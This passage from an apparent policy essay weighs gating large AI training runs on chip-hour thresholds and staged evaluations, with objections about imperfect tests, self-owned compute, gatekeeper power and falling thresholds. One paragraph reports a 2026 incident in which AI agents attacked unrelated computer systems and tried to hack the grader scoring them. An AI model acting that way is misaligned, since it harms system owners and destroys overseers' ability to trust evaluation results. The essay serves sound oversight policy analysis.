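| To 1.6 × 10^26 (day 90) | 129.6 million | The same tests again, and a plan for safeguards on the finished model | The same, with a hash of the plan | The agency |
| Large-scale inference | Set separately | A full evaluation of the finished model and its safeguards | Hash of the weights in service, matching the weights tested | The agency, with a right of appeal |

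The notice comes from Heim and colleagues, the security audit comes from the standards in Order 14141, and the checkpoints come from the draft treaty. The dangers to test for are those in Anthropic's draft bill.

The limits are set in chip-hours because the provider can read these from its billing records. At 34% utilisation, one H100 performs about 1.2 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 8.3 million chip-hours give about 10^25. If the limit were instead 10^26 FLOP and the provider assumed the chips ran at full speed, it would stop the run on day 20 instead of day 57. Chip-hour limits avoid that mistake, but a developer that raised its utilisation to 45% would get about a third more training from each portion.

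Waiting for results would cost money. If the whole cluster stood idle for three days at each of the three gates during training, the developer would lose 13 million chip-hours, a tenth of the run. It could avoid most of this loss by submitting a checkpoint three days early and continuing to train while the evaluators worked. That is reasonable at the later gates, but at the first one the evaluators would be testing a model that had trained for only three days.

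Evaluators would also have to guess what a partly trained model could do once training is finished. Developers usually add much of a model's skill at following instructions and using tools after pre-training, so evaluators would need to fine-tune a copy of the checkpoint before testing it. The scheme would have to set aside compute for this.

A dishonest developer could give evaluators a weaker model than the one it is training on the cluster. The evaluator's signature would then show only that some model had passed, so the log has to contain proof that the evaluators tested the model being trained. The snapshots and signed statements described in the previous section could in principle provide that proof.

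### Objections and replies

#### Tests can be wrong

Suppose a test recognises a dangerous model 80% of the time. If the errors at the three gates during training were independent, the chance of missing the danger every time would be:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

But evaluators who use the same methods at every gate tend to repeat the same mistake, so the chance could stay close to 20%. False alarms also add up. If each gate wrongly stopped 5% of safe models, about 14% of safe runs would be stopped at least once.

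Models may also interfere with their evaluations. Amodei describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. If a model can corrupt its evaluation, a passing result is poor evidence for giving it more compute.

Amodei proposes placing evaluators inside the company, where they can examine the training process as well as the model, as bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. They would see much more than a cloud provider could, but they would need reliable records. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that oversight begins too late unless companies make those records as events happen and someone truly independent checks them. Under Anthropic's draft bill, developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the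 payment did not depend on the results, though an evaluator could still hope for repeat business.

Defenders of a gate can also reply that officials need not treat passing an imperfect test as proof of safety, and that a failure would still give them a reason to look more closely while the run was paused. This reply works best if failures are rare enough for officials to examine each one. Faced with the same uncertainty, Scher and colleagues would ban large runs outright, however well the model had done in its tests, because nobody knows where the danger begins.

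#### Developers can use their own machines

A rule that covered only cloud customers would miss a large part of the industry. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which rely mainly on their own machines, accounted for about 52% of the compute that the five largest American developers used in December 2025. The rule would also give the other developers a reason to buy their own chips, particularly if they expected to fail a test.

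The remedy is to attach the duty to the data centre, whoever owns it. Order 14141 did this on federal land, and the draft treaty would do it everywhere. Heim and colleagues suggest that governments might license compute providers, as they license operators of other critical infrastructure. Where a company supplies its own compute, someone else would have to control access to it. Under the draft treaty, on-site inspectors would do this.

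A developer could also take its last checkpoint abroad and continue training there. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A national gate might still be worth having if evaluators could find and fix serious faults in weeks, as the staged run roughly assumes.

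#### The gatekeeper gains power

Whoever decides when a developer gets more compute can decide which companies succeed. A cloud provider would have a conflict of interest if the customer also competed with it, as Anthropic does with Google. A government could delay a company it disliked or demand favours unrelated to safety. Other aims can easily enter the same contract. Under Order 14141, the lease that provided for safety evaluations also committed the tenant to sell the government access to its models for military and intelligence use. Under the draft treaty, either superpower could refuse to allow another country's training run.

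Dividing the work would limit this power. In the staged run, the provider checks documents and turns machines on or off, an evaluator runs the tests, and an agency decides. Heim and colleagues also call for a right of appeal. A law could set a deadline for each decision and release the compute automatically if the agency missed it, although a dangerous run might then continue because the agency was overworked. The high bar in Anthropic's draft bill also protects developers from arbitrary officials, but critics say the same bar would make a dangerous model hard to stop.

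Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would create some risk of authoritarian misuse, but argue that an uncontrolled race creates more. That comparison depends on how likely one thinks advanced AI is to escape human control. People who consider this unlikely have little reason to accept such a powerful gatekeeper.

#### Fixed thresholds lose their meaning

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. This measures the price of using AI, and it falls partly because hardware gets cheaper, so the computation needed to train a model of a given ability probably falls more slowly. The table shows how much training compute would match a 10^26 run of today if the requirement fell 13-fold a year, and if it fell only threefold:

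| Years from now | Falling threefold a year | Falling 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 7.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

Even at the slower rate, a developer could match today's 10^26 run after two years with about a tenth of the compute, and so stay below a fixed threshold. The draft treaty has the same problem because its two main thresholds are a factor of 100 apart. A run small enough to escape monitoring would match today's banned runs after about four years at the slower rate, or 22 months at the faster one.

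Regulators can lower the threshold, as Heim and colleagues recommend, but each reduction covers more customers. Reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 38,000 H100s, while 10^25 takes 3,800 and 10^24 only 380. Evaluators who could handle a few frontier developers might not be able to handle everyone with 380 chips. The treaty would let the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree. It would also restrict research into better training methods, which is far more intrusive than controlling chips.

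Order 14141 defined a frontier data centre as one able to develop a model that roughly matched the best of its time, rather than by a fixed number. Such a definition keeps up with the leading developers, but it stops covering a dangerous ability once they have moved on and smaller developers can reproduce it cheaply. Defenders can answer that by the time smaller developers catch up, evaluators will have studied the ability in the leaders' models and governments will have had some time to prepare.
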